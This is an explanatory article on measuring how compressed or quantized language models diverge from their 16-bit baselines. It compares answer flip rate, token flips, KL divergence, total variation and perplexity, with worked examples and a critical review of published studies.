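# Flip rate and KL divergence as measures of how far an optimised language model moves from its baseline

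## Compression, output probabilities and the measures compared

Flip rate and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measure how far a language model's outputs move when engineers compress the model or make it more efficient to run. Flip rate is the share of answers that change, while KL divergence compares the probabilities from which the answers come. Both compare the optimised model with a baseline, usually the original release with 16-bit weights, which the optimised model is meant to replace.

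A compressed model is usually checked by its benchmark score, which doesn't show whether it gets the same questions right as the original. Both models can score 70% on an exam while getting different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changed answers "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, and later papers on the subject build on their definitions.

### From scores to the next token

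A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one, which gives the next-token distribution. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, predicting the word after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

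The system then has to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Most systems that sample also let the user set a temperature, which divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so one different token early on can change everything after it.

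Small errors in the logits are enough to cause this. In the textbook example, the logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than that of "the". Suppose compression lowers the logit of "all" by 0.2 and raises that of "the" by 0.2. The probability of "all" becomes roughly 0.37 and that of "the" roughly 0.40, so greedy decoding now picks "the".

### What compression does to the network

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, and they take up most of its memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion weights and occupies 159.4 GB (Rose, *Quantization from the ground up*, 2026), which is two bytes, or 16 bits, per weight. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits.

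*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic scheme in which the software divides the weights into small blocks, of 32 for instance, and stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each block. It then stores each weight as a small whole number. If the weights in a block run from −0.7 to 0.8, four bits give sixteen levels spaced 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.234 becomes level 9, which the software reads back as −0.7 + 9 × 0.1 = 0.2, an error of 0.034. With the scale and offset included, a block of 32 takes 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight, which would shrink the 159 GB model to about 50 GB.

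Newer formats are less uniform. The "K-quants" of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, also compress the scales. They use more bits, such as 6, for the parts of the network where errors do the most harm, and 3 or 4 for the rest. Some methods also quantize the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes as it runs. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations.

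Each rounding error is small, but there are billions of them, and they pass through many layers before they reach the logits. In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) studied the effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at 3 bits per weight. At most positions the most probable token stayed the same, but the probabilities spread out, much as they would at a higher temperature. At a temperature setting of 0.6, the 3-bit model's distributions were on average as spread out as the 16-bit model's at 0.74. Adding random noise of the same size to the 16-bit model's logits did not have this effect. The extra spread came from positions where the model was already unsure, while the probabilities of nearly certain tokens hardly changed. Three bits is aggressive compression, and a 4-bit version of the same model showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

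Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes larger units, such as whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. Layer removal deletes entire transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network's depth. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed layers from pretrained models, and accuracy on standard benchmarks held up when the last few layers were removed. Accuracy suffers more on problems that a model has to work through step by step. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pruned models stay well below the unpruned baseline on such problems, even after further training on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

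### Grading one model by itself

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Many of the results in this field come from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. The model reads a question and its four options, and the evaluator checks whether the letter it gives is correct. In other benchmarks, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to the full wording of each option and counts the most probable option as the answer. Either way, a correct answer with a probability of 0.35 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.99.

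Perplexity needs no questions. The evaluator runs the model along an existing text and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i ln p(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)) )

Here w_i is the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, but this matters little here because a compressed model normally splits text the same way as its baseline.

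Both numbers are averages, so changes can cancel out. For example, a baseline might give the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. A compressed copy that halves the first to 0.25 and doubles the second to 0.4 has the same perplexity, about 3.16, because the product of the probabilities is 0.1 in both cases.

Dutta and colleagues call accuracy and perplexity *capability metrics* because they measure how well a model performs by itself. They class flips and KL divergence as *distance metrics*, which measure how far a model's outputs are from the baseline's. A compressed model can do better on a capability metric and worse on a distance metric. For example, if it happens to correctly answer a question its baseline got wrong, its accuracy and its distance from the baseline both increase.

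### Counting changed answers

An answer flip is a question whose answer goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between the baseline and the optimised model. The flip rate is the share of such questions:

Flip rate = (right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right) / N

Flip rate is something of a hybrid measure, because counting answer flips requires both a baseline and an answer key. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the baseline gets 700 right. After compression, the model gets 40 of those 700 wrong and 40 of the other 300 right.

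| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Baseline wrong | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70% before and 70% after. The flip rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relation between the two numbers as an identity. They call the gains "leapfrogs" and the losses "drops", and for a benchmark that marks each question simply right or wrong,

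new score = old score + (gains − losses) / N

The score depends on the difference between gains and losses, while the flip rate depends on their sum. In the tally above, the difference is zero. With 50 gains and 30 losses, the new score would have been 72%, and with 10 gains and 70 losses it would have been 64%. The flip rate is 8% in all three cases, so it measures how much has changed but not whether the change was for better or worse.

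Compression can change a model's answers with little effect on its accuracy. Qamar and colleagues quantized Teuken-7B, an open European model, to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical common sense. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of the answers flipped.

In the table, both models are wrong on 260 questions. Some of these answers may also have changed, for instance from B in the baseline to D in the compressed model when the right answer is A. Dutta and colleagues leave such cases out of the flip rate for two reasons. When a model has to write out its answer, as on GSM8K, two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong output, so counting these cases would inflate the rate by marking nearly every question that both get wrong as changed. On multiple-choice tests, they suggest, users may not much care which wrong answer they get.

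That suggestion is easier to dispute, because a user who acts on a wrong answer may care a good deal which one it is. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the flips that Dutta and colleagues report by 19% on Hellaswag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short descriptions, and by 43% on MMLU. A 43% increase would raise the 8% in the tally to more than 11%. The published flip rate is best read as the share of questions on which correctness changed, which is lower than the share of answers that changed.

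Many papers also use "flip" for a position in a text at which the most probable next token differs between the two models. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), which compares low-precision and high-precision runs of one small model, the flip rate is the share of generation steps at which the top token changes. Athmaram and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. They cite Dutta and colleagues on answers that switch between correct and incorrect, and a few pages later they call a token "flipped" when quantization has changed the top choice. Here *answer flip* means a change between right and wrong on a benchmark question, and *token flip* means a change of the most probable token. Token flips can be counted without an answer key, because neither token is treated as correct. A written answer may contain many token flips and still end in the same result, but a single one may also be enough to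 make it wrong.

### Comparing the probabilities themselves

Two models that write freely soon produce different texts, after which it makes little sense to compare them token by token. Evaluators avoid this problem with teacher forcing, in which they feed both models the same fixed text and compare their next-token predictions at every position. The name comes from training, where the model always receives the correct preceding tokens instead of its own predictions. The fixed text can be ordinary prose or something the baseline wrote earlier. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses both.

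Write P_t for the baseline's next-token distribution at position t, Q_t for the optimised model's, and T for the number of positions. Then

Token flip rate = (1/T) × (number of positions where the top token of P_t differs from that of Q_t)

KL divergence = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v P_t(v) ln( P_t(v) / Q_t(v) )

Total variation = (1/T) Σ_t ½ Σ_v |P_t(v) − Q_t(v)|

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each token and averages these logarithms, weighted by the baseline's probabilities. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. Some authors use base 2, which gives bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

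Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other, so a value of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability has moved. The formula includes the ½ because any probability that leaves one token arrives at another, and the sum of differences would otherwise count it twice. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term expected acceptance rate for one minus total variation, averaged over positions.

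One more quantity belongs to the baseline alone. The top margin is the gap in probability between a model's first and second choice:

Top margin = p(first choice) − p(second choice)

Dutta and colleagues measure the margin between the options of a multiple-choice question, and Felicio measures it between tokens. When the margin is small, a slight disturbance can swap the top two options or tokens.

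Two examples with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, show how these measures can come apart.

| | Close contest | Clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (A, B, C) | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Compressed (A, B, C) | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 |
| Baseline's top margin | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence | about 0.014 nats | about 0.037 nats |
| Total variation | 0.08 | 0.10 |
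| Token flip | yes, from A to B | no |

In the close contest, the KL divergence is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.42) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.48) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.10). The terms are 0.087, −0.073 and 0, which add up to 0.014. Total variation is (0.08 + 0.08 + 0)/2 = 0.08, so 8% of the total probability has moved from A to B. This puts B ahead because A led by only 0.10.

With the clear favourite, the KL terms are 0.106, −0.042 and −0.028, which sum to 0.037. That is more than two and a half times the divergence of the close contest, and total variation is also a little larger. But A started with a lead of 0.84 and still leads by 0.68. A greedy decoder would choose A in both models, so the reader would notice nothing. A sampler would pick something other than A 20% of the time, up from 10%, and a reader might well notice that over a long text.

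These numbers show what can happen at a single position, not that flipped tokens usually have the lower divergence. Athmaram and colleagues found the reverse in their 3-bit model, where flipped tokens were a small share of the text but accounted for most of the divergence.

KL divergence is never negative, although single terms in the sum can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A KL divergence of exactly zero at every position in a text therefore guarantees that the model's output probabilities on that text have not changed, which an unchanged accuracy does not guarantee.

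KL divergence is also asymmetric. In the example of the clear favourite, swapping the baseline and compressed model raises the value from 0.037 to 0.044. This is one reason it is not a metric in the strict mathematical sense, and only loosely a "distance". Most papers on compression put the baseline first, as the formula above does. The sum then grows when the compressed model gives little probability to a token that the baseline considers likely, whereas the reversed version grows when the compressed model puts probability where the baseline had almost none. Felicio prefers the usual order because the question is how compression disturbs the baseline's choices.

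KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose that, in the example with a clear favourite, the compressed model cuts the probability of C from 0.04 to one in a million and gives the difference to A. Only 4% of the probability has moved, so total variation is about 0.04, but KL divergence rises to 0.38 nats, ten times the value in the table. If C fell to exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Qamar and colleagues prefer total variation for this reason; it always lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both directions. They also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays bounded because it compares each distribution with the midpoint between the two.

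Researchers disagree about whether these measures should decide which compressed model to use. Dutta and colleagues hold that a compressed model is a drop-in replacement for its baseline and should affect users as little as possible, so its makers should report its distance from the baseline along with its scores. Nikolić and colleagues found that lightly compressed models with lower KL divergence tend to change fewer answers, but that KL divergence barely predicts which of these models scores higher overall. For a user who only wants correct answers, the score may be all that matters.

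## The case for measuring distance from the baseline

Companies compress a model to make it cheaper to run, not to give it new abilities. Before compressing it, they may have written prompts, checked answers and set confidence thresholds for the original. If the compressed version answers one question in twenty differently, they can't fully rely on that work, even if the new answers are right just as often. This is the practical reason for judging a compressed model as a drop-in replacement, as Dutta and colleagues do.

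### Churn, forgetting and loyalty

The same complaint arose earlier about classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as emails or photographs into categories. Their owners often retrain them on newer data. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues pointed out that a new version should ideally only correct the old one's mistakes, but in practice many predictions change, with gains and losses that cancel out. They called this unnecessary churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines churn as the share of cases on which two models' predictions differ. Suppose the old model is right in 90% of cases and the new one in 91%. Churn is 1% if the new model fixed 1% of cases and broke none, but 19% if it fixed 10% and broke 9%.

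Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied image classifiers and counted only the answers that changed from right to wrong, which they called negative flips. They argued that consistency between versions can matter as much in practice as the overall error rate. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, showed that training a model under a limit on churn is equivalent to distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old one's outputs. Compression usually brings in very little new data, so there is less reason to accept changed answers than after retraining, where new data can justify some churn.

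Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for damage that average accuracy does not show. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and compared their most common prediction for each image with that of 30 unpruned networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, removing half the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%. But accuracy in 170 categories rose or fell significantly more than the average, and the most common prediction changed for 2,193 images. Images of this kind were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified 39.8% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set.

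Pruning probably didn't cause all of those changes. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which hardly alters a network, still gave 2,019 changed images. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each method, so random differences in training could account for much of the count.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to compressed versions of BERT, an early language model used mainly for classification, in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (2021). They defined label loyalty as the share of inputs on which the compressed model gives the same label as the original, whether or not the label is right. Probability loyalty is one minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' output probabilities. They wanted to know how far the "production model" that people use differs from the "development model" that engineers tested. A shift in the probabilities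 could also disrupt systems that save time by stopping the computation once the model is confident enough.

The compressed models ranked differently on loyalty than on accuracy. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two 8-bit versions of BERT had label loyalties of 89.6% and 89.7%, but accuracies of 80.7% and 83.4% and probability loyalties of 80.8% and 88.2%. So two models can keep nearly the same share of the original's labels and still differ in accuracy and in the probabilities they assign to the labels.

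### Flips under six quantization schemes

In a July 2024 preprint and a fuller version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Dutta and colleagues argued for measuring how far a compressed large language model moves from its baseline. The preprint covered Llama-2 and Yi chat models. The NeurIPS version added Llama-3 and Qwen2, bringing the total to ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. These models are now old, and several of the compression methods have newer alternatives.

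The six schemes came from four pieces of software. The authors ran bitsandbytes at 8 and 4 bits, GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits and SmoothQuant at 8 bits. GPTQ and AWQ compress only the weights and use sample text to limit the damage, while SmoothQuant also compresses the activations. The main comparison used seven tests, including MMLU, PIQA and Hellaswag. These are the results on MMLU for two of the models, with the change in accuracy in percentage points:

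| Scheme | Llama-2-7B chat: accuracy | Flips | Llama-2-70B chat: accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

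For the larger model, all six accuracies are within 0.8 points of the baseline, but 4-bit bitsandbytes flips more than twenty times as many answers as 8-bit GPTQ. The paper summarises its main comparison as accuracy changes of 0 to 2% with flip rates of up to 13.6%. But the highest flip rate came with an accuracy loss of 2.36 points, which many evaluators would notice without counting flips. The newer models sometimes lost more accuracy. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, Llama-3-8B lost 4.5 points on MMLU, with a flip rate of 17.3%.

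Other kinds of compression gave similar results on Llama-2-13B. Dutta and colleagues repeated Gromov and colleagues' layer-removal experiment and found that flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed. Flips also rose steadily under Wanda, a pruning method, while accuracy barely changed.

The NeurIPS version of the paper also tests Llama-3-8B with random noise added to its weights and no compression. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy went from 53.2% to 53.5% and 6.05% of answers flipped. Any small disturbance can apparently produce flips, so a gain in accuracy after compression doesn't mean the model has learned something.

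Harder tests tend to have more flips, though the paper overstates the contrast. Its text reports flip rates of 8–16% for 4-bit bitsandbytes on MMLU and 3–6% on the easier PIQA. The MMLU figures match a table that also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. The paper's own definition of a flip excludes those changes, and without them the MMLU range for the Llama-2 and Yi models is 5.7–10.9%.

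Flip rates were highest on tasks where the model has to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, Dutta and colleagues gave a range of 12–30% for bitsandbytes in the preprint and 10–25% in the NeurIPS version. The NeurIPS tables run from 2.8% for 8-bit Qwen2-72B to 27.5% for 4-bit Llama-3-8B. High flip rates sometimes came with a large drop in accuracy and sometimes with almost none. Llama-2-70B at 8 bits had 14.3% flips, but its accuracy only went from 54.6% to 54.3% because gains and losses nearly balanced. The 4-bit Llama-3-8B lost 12.9 points of accuracy, so about 20% of its answers went from right to wrong and about 7% from wrong to right.

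One GSM8K question asks how much money Janet makes from selling eggs at $2 each. The 16-bit Llama-3-8B correctly worked out that 9 eggs were left to sell, but left out the price and answered $9. The 4-bit version answered $18, which is right. On another question, the 4-bit version kept repeating the same sentences and never reached an answer. Such failures rose from 2.0% of questions at 16 bits to 3.7% at 4 bits.

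These benchmark runs used greedy decoding, which chooses tokens without randomness. Dutta and colleagues showed why this matters with BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly. With sampling switched on, the flip rate between two runs of the same 16-bit Llama-3-8B was 23.5%. The flip rate between the first run and an 8-bit version was 24.6%, nearly all of which could be due to sampling. Sampling at such settings already causes more flips than mild compression would add.

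"Accuracy is Not All You Need" compares flips with KL divergence. Across combinations of model and compression scheme on MMLU, the Spearman correlation was 0.981, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the combinations identically. The combinations range from 8-bit GPTQ, which changes almost nothing, to 4-bit schemes that flip a tenth of the answers. A high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range than among models that are all close to their baselines.

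### Do flips mean worse writing?

Changed answers may matter to users even if the new ones are right as often as the old ones. Dutta and colleagues checked whether models with more flips also wrote worse free-form text. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests, with GPT-4 grading the replies out of ten. The 16-bit Llama-2-70B chat model scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to have lower MT-Bench scores, with a rank correlation of −0.75. The correlation between accuracy and MT-Bench scores was only 0.36.

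The smaller models don't fit this pattern. Llama-2-13B chat scored 6.52 at 16 bits, 6.86 with SmoothQuant and 6.81 with 4-bit bitsandbytes, though each scheme flipped more than 8% of its MMLU answers. The paper attributes such gains to errors in GPT-4's grading. But if grading errors can add about 0.3 points to one model's score, they could also account for some of the 70B model's losses of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 8-bit GPTQ version of the 70B model flipped only 0.26% of MMLU answers and still scored 0.2 points below the baseline.

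The authors also read replies from the 70B model themselves. They found problems in about 30 cases and described ten. For example, the 4-bit model didn't begin a story with the sentence it was given, and it included some books from 1954 when asked to list only those published after 1980. They judged the 4-bit model clearly worse than the 16-bit one, with the 8-bit model in between.

The authors chose the ten examples from the cases with problems, so we can't tell from them how common the problems are. The judgements are also open to dispute. One question asks what happens to a satellite in a circular orbit when its speed decreases. The authors accept both the 16-bit model's answer, that the orbit gets larger, and its explanation. A slower circular orbit is larger, but according to the explanation, the satellite's potential energy stays constant while its altitude rises, which is impossible.

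Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the reading is subjective. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the change may not make results worse. They also accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. So their evidence that answers change is much stronger than their evidence that users are worse off.

### Replications in 2026

Later studies confirm that many answers change even when accuracy barely does, and find that newer compression methods change fewer answers than older ones. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected public results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and a test, for models with between 1.3 and 405 billion weights. The median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 pairings the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline,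 but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

Some of the exact matches are luck, because many of the tests are short. In the most extreme case, a model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others on a test of 198 questions.

Singh's data also show lower flip rates in newer quantizations. The median was 13.7% for volunteers' quantizations of models from 2023 and 4.8% for a single vendor's more recent quantizations of Llama-3.1. The changes in accuracy shrank by almost the same factor, from 2.6 points to 0.9. The two groups also cover different models and tests, so better compression may not explain the whole improvement.

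At 8 bits the changes can be very small. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three small models on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, or about 55 decisions, although between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction. The 8-bit versions disagreed with the 16-bit ones on about 1% of decisions. The developers had fine-tuned these models with small add-on sets of weights. Merging the add-ons into the main 16-bit weights, which few people would call compression, changed about half as many decisions (0.5%).

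Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, proposed a measure called Correctness Agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. If both models are 60% accurate, it can lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. It contains the same information as the flip rate once the two accuracies are known:

Flip rate = baseline accuracy + compressed accuracy − 2 × Correctness Agreement

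The paper tested four models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. Its highest agreement score was 0.682, for a 6-bit Mistral-7B on ARC. The paper reports this as a flip rate of 31.8%, but subtracting the score from 1 also counts every question that both models get wrong. The 6-bit model's reported accuracy is 0.710, against 0.808 for the baseline. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting twice the agreement score gives a flip rate of 15.4%.

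Even that figure is doubtful. The same model's accuracy fell by almost ten points between 16 and 8 bits and then stayed level down to 4 bits, whereas in other studies 8-bit compression has very little effect. A more likely explanation is that the baseline was tested with different software or settings. The paper's formulas are useful, but its results are weak evidence of what quantization does.

Singh's work also gives a reason to count flips for people who care only about accuracy. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a compressed model is within 2 points of its baseline. Each flip pushes the measured difference up or down by one question, so more flips make the difference noisier and the test has to be longer. If the true difference is zero, a standard test with an 80% chance of success needs about

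n = 6.18 × flip rate / margin²

questions. With a flip rate of 14%, Singh's median for MMLU, and a margin of 0.02, this gives 2,164 questions. Doubling the flip rate would double the number.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It isn't obvious why accuracy should stay about the same when so many answers change. Most models get more questions right than wrong, so more answers can change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On a four-option question, a right answer can also change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer becomes right only if it changes to the one correct option.

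Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin between answer options. On MMLU, the average top margin of Llama-2-70B chat was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression changes the probabilities by roughly the same amount on most questions, so the answers with small margins change most often. For this model, 84% of MMLU answers stayed the same under all six compression schemes, and their average margin was 0.73. Answers that changed under three schemes had an average margin of 0.10.

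Wrong answers therefore change more often than right ones. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, 5.0% of the 70B model's right answers changed and 13.2% of its wrong ones. This difference alone would not keep accuracy steady. Suppose the baseline gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The quantised model would lose 5.0% of those, or 30 answers. About 53 of the 400 wrong answers would change, and if a third of those became right by chance, the model would gain about 18. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 points.

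The model did better than that. Its baseline accuracy was 63.2%, its accuracy fell by 0.78 points and 5.65% of its answers flipped. So it lost 3.2 points and gained 2.4. Wrong answers that changed made up 4.9% of all questions, which means that half of them became right, not a third. The same calculation for the other Llama-2 and Yi models gives:

| 4-bit bitsandbytes on MMLU | Baseline accuracy | Lost | Gained | Changed wrong answers that became right |
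|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 47.2% | 6.1 points | 4.6 points | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 53.5% | 4.7 points | 3.4 points | 43% |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 63.2% | 3.2 points | 2.4 points | 50% |
| Yi-6B chat | 63.0% | 6.5 points | 4.4 points | 50% |
| Yi-34B chat | 74.9% | 4.5 points | 2.9 points | 60% |

Dutta and colleagues note that when a wrong answer changes, the odds of it becoming right are better than one in three, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. When a model is wrong, the right option is often its second choice, and a small disturbance is most likely to swap the top two. The table shows how much the balance between gains and losses depends on this. Even so, all five models lost more correct answers than they gained.

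If the right option and one rival are nearly tied on 100 questions, the baseline will pick the right one on about 50 of them. If compression then reverses half of the right choices and half of the wrong ones, the model loses about 25 right answers and gains about 25, whatever its accuracy on the rest of the test. Where the gap is a little wider, a good model favours the right option more often than the rival, which would explain the small net loss.

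This account holds only if changes happen mostly at small margins and compression raises margins as often as it lowers them. Studies of single tokens support both conditions. In *Precision on Demand*, Khan and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B write GSM8K solutions with 8-bit weights, then checked which token the same model would choose with 4-bit weights. The top token changed at 3.79% of 36,724 steps. They tested whether a small gap between the top two logits or high entropy (probability spread over many tokens) predicted a change. When one changed step and one unchanged step are picked at random, the changed step has the smaller gap 96% of the time and the higher entropy 93% of the time.

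Few tokens changed, but when the 4-bit model generated text freely, it typically diverged from the 8-bit model's text within the first few words. It solved 55.3% of 150 problems, compared with 64.0% for the 8-bit model, but the gap is uncertain with a sample this small.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests near-ties in two models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. When the top margin was below 0.1, 4-bit compression changed 47% of one model's choices and 51% of the other's, about as often as a coin toss would. Felicio found that at fragile positions in 372 compressed or otherwise disturbed models, the top-ranked token's lead shrank in 50.4% of cases. So the number of token flips depends mainly on how many positions in the text are close to a tie.

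Wrong answers can also be less stable than right ones in an uncompressed model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the effect of rewording questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 was right on 76.3% of the original questions. Rewording turned 5.8% of its right answers wrong and 13.5% of its wrong answers right. The first change lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and the second raised it by 3.2, much like the changes in the 4-bit models above. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the two rates were closer, at 13.2% and 15.5%. A user who rewords a question may therefore see as many changed answers as one who switches to a compressed model.

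Some effects of compression are asymmetric. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. Compression to 4 bits changed 265 of 9,000 answers and barely moved accuracy, but it could shift the scores behind the answers towards those the model gives when an average of many images replaces the picture. A consistent shift like this could make a model rely less on the picture, and a count of flips would not show this until the answers began to change.

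### Does perplexity hide the damage?

Dutta and colleagues make a similar argument about perplexity. They compared the log-probabilities that the 16-bit and compressed versions of Llama-2-13B gave each token of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The differences looked like symmetric noise around zero, which would cancel out in perplexity however large it was.

In one experiment, random noise was added to a model's log-probabilities. As the noise grew, the share of WikiText-2 tokens that the model would have chosen itself fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, and KL divergence from the baseline rose to 5.67 nats, but perplexity stayed at 5.70 throughout.

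That result can't hold for a real model. Random noise added to the log-probabilities makes the probabilities sum to more than one, because the exponential magnifies increases more than decreases. Softmax then scales every probability down, which lowers the probability of the actual next token on average. With this kind of noise, the average rise in log-perplexity equals the KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 5.67 nats, perplexity should have risen from 5.70 to about 1,650. The constant value suggests that perplexity was computed without rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

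A more general version of this reply applies to compression. Suppose the test text is a sample from the baseline itself, so that each token v appears with the baseline's probability P(v). The expected rise in log-perplexity when Q replaces P is then

Σ_v P(v) [ ln P(v) − ln Q(v) ]

which is the definition of KL divergence. Gains and losses on single tokens can still offset each other, but over a long text from the baseline the losses must win, by exactly the KL divergence. WikiText-2 isn't a sample from Llama-2, but the figures of Dutta and colleagues come close to the rule anyway:

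| Llama-2-13B on WikiText-2 | Perplexity | Rise in log-perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 4.57 | | |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 4.57 | 0.000 | 0.00008 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 4.61 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 4.68 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 4.72 | 0.032 | 0.03 |

In this case perplexity also showed the change, rising by about as much as the KL divergence, although a reader might well dismiss a move from 4.57 to 4.72 as too small to matter.

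The differences looked symmetric because their spread is much larger than their average. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-probability differences on text from the baseline. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore means a typical difference of about 0.2 per token, which is ten times the average rise of 0.02 and makes that rise barely visible on a plot.

One advantage of KL divergence over perplexity is that it needs less text to detect a small change. Perplexity uses only the token that happened to come next, whereas KL divergence doesn't depend on which token that was. If positions were independent, perplexity would reveal a rise of 0.02 in a few hundred tokens, but would need about 100,000 to reveal a rise of 0.00008.

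The other advantage of KL divergence is that it rises even when a model's move away from its baseline lowers perplexity on human-written text. This can happen when compression brings the model's probabilities closer to the writer's choices by chance.

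## The case for judging a compressed model by its task results

Someone who asks a model a question wants a right answer, and usually doesn't care whether the original model would have given the same one. Suppose a baseline gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A perfect copy would repeat the 300 mistakes and have a flip rate of zero, while a model that got all 1,000 right would have a flip rate of 30%, higher than the worst GSM8K result that Dutta and colleagues report. KL divergence is likewise lowest for a model that is exactly as confident in the baseline's wrong answers as the baseline was.

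The example is extreme, since compression won't turn a model that scores 70% into a perfect one. But around 40% of the flips in Dutta and colleagues' 4-bit MMLU results were changes from wrong to right, and the flip rate counts all of them against the compressed model.

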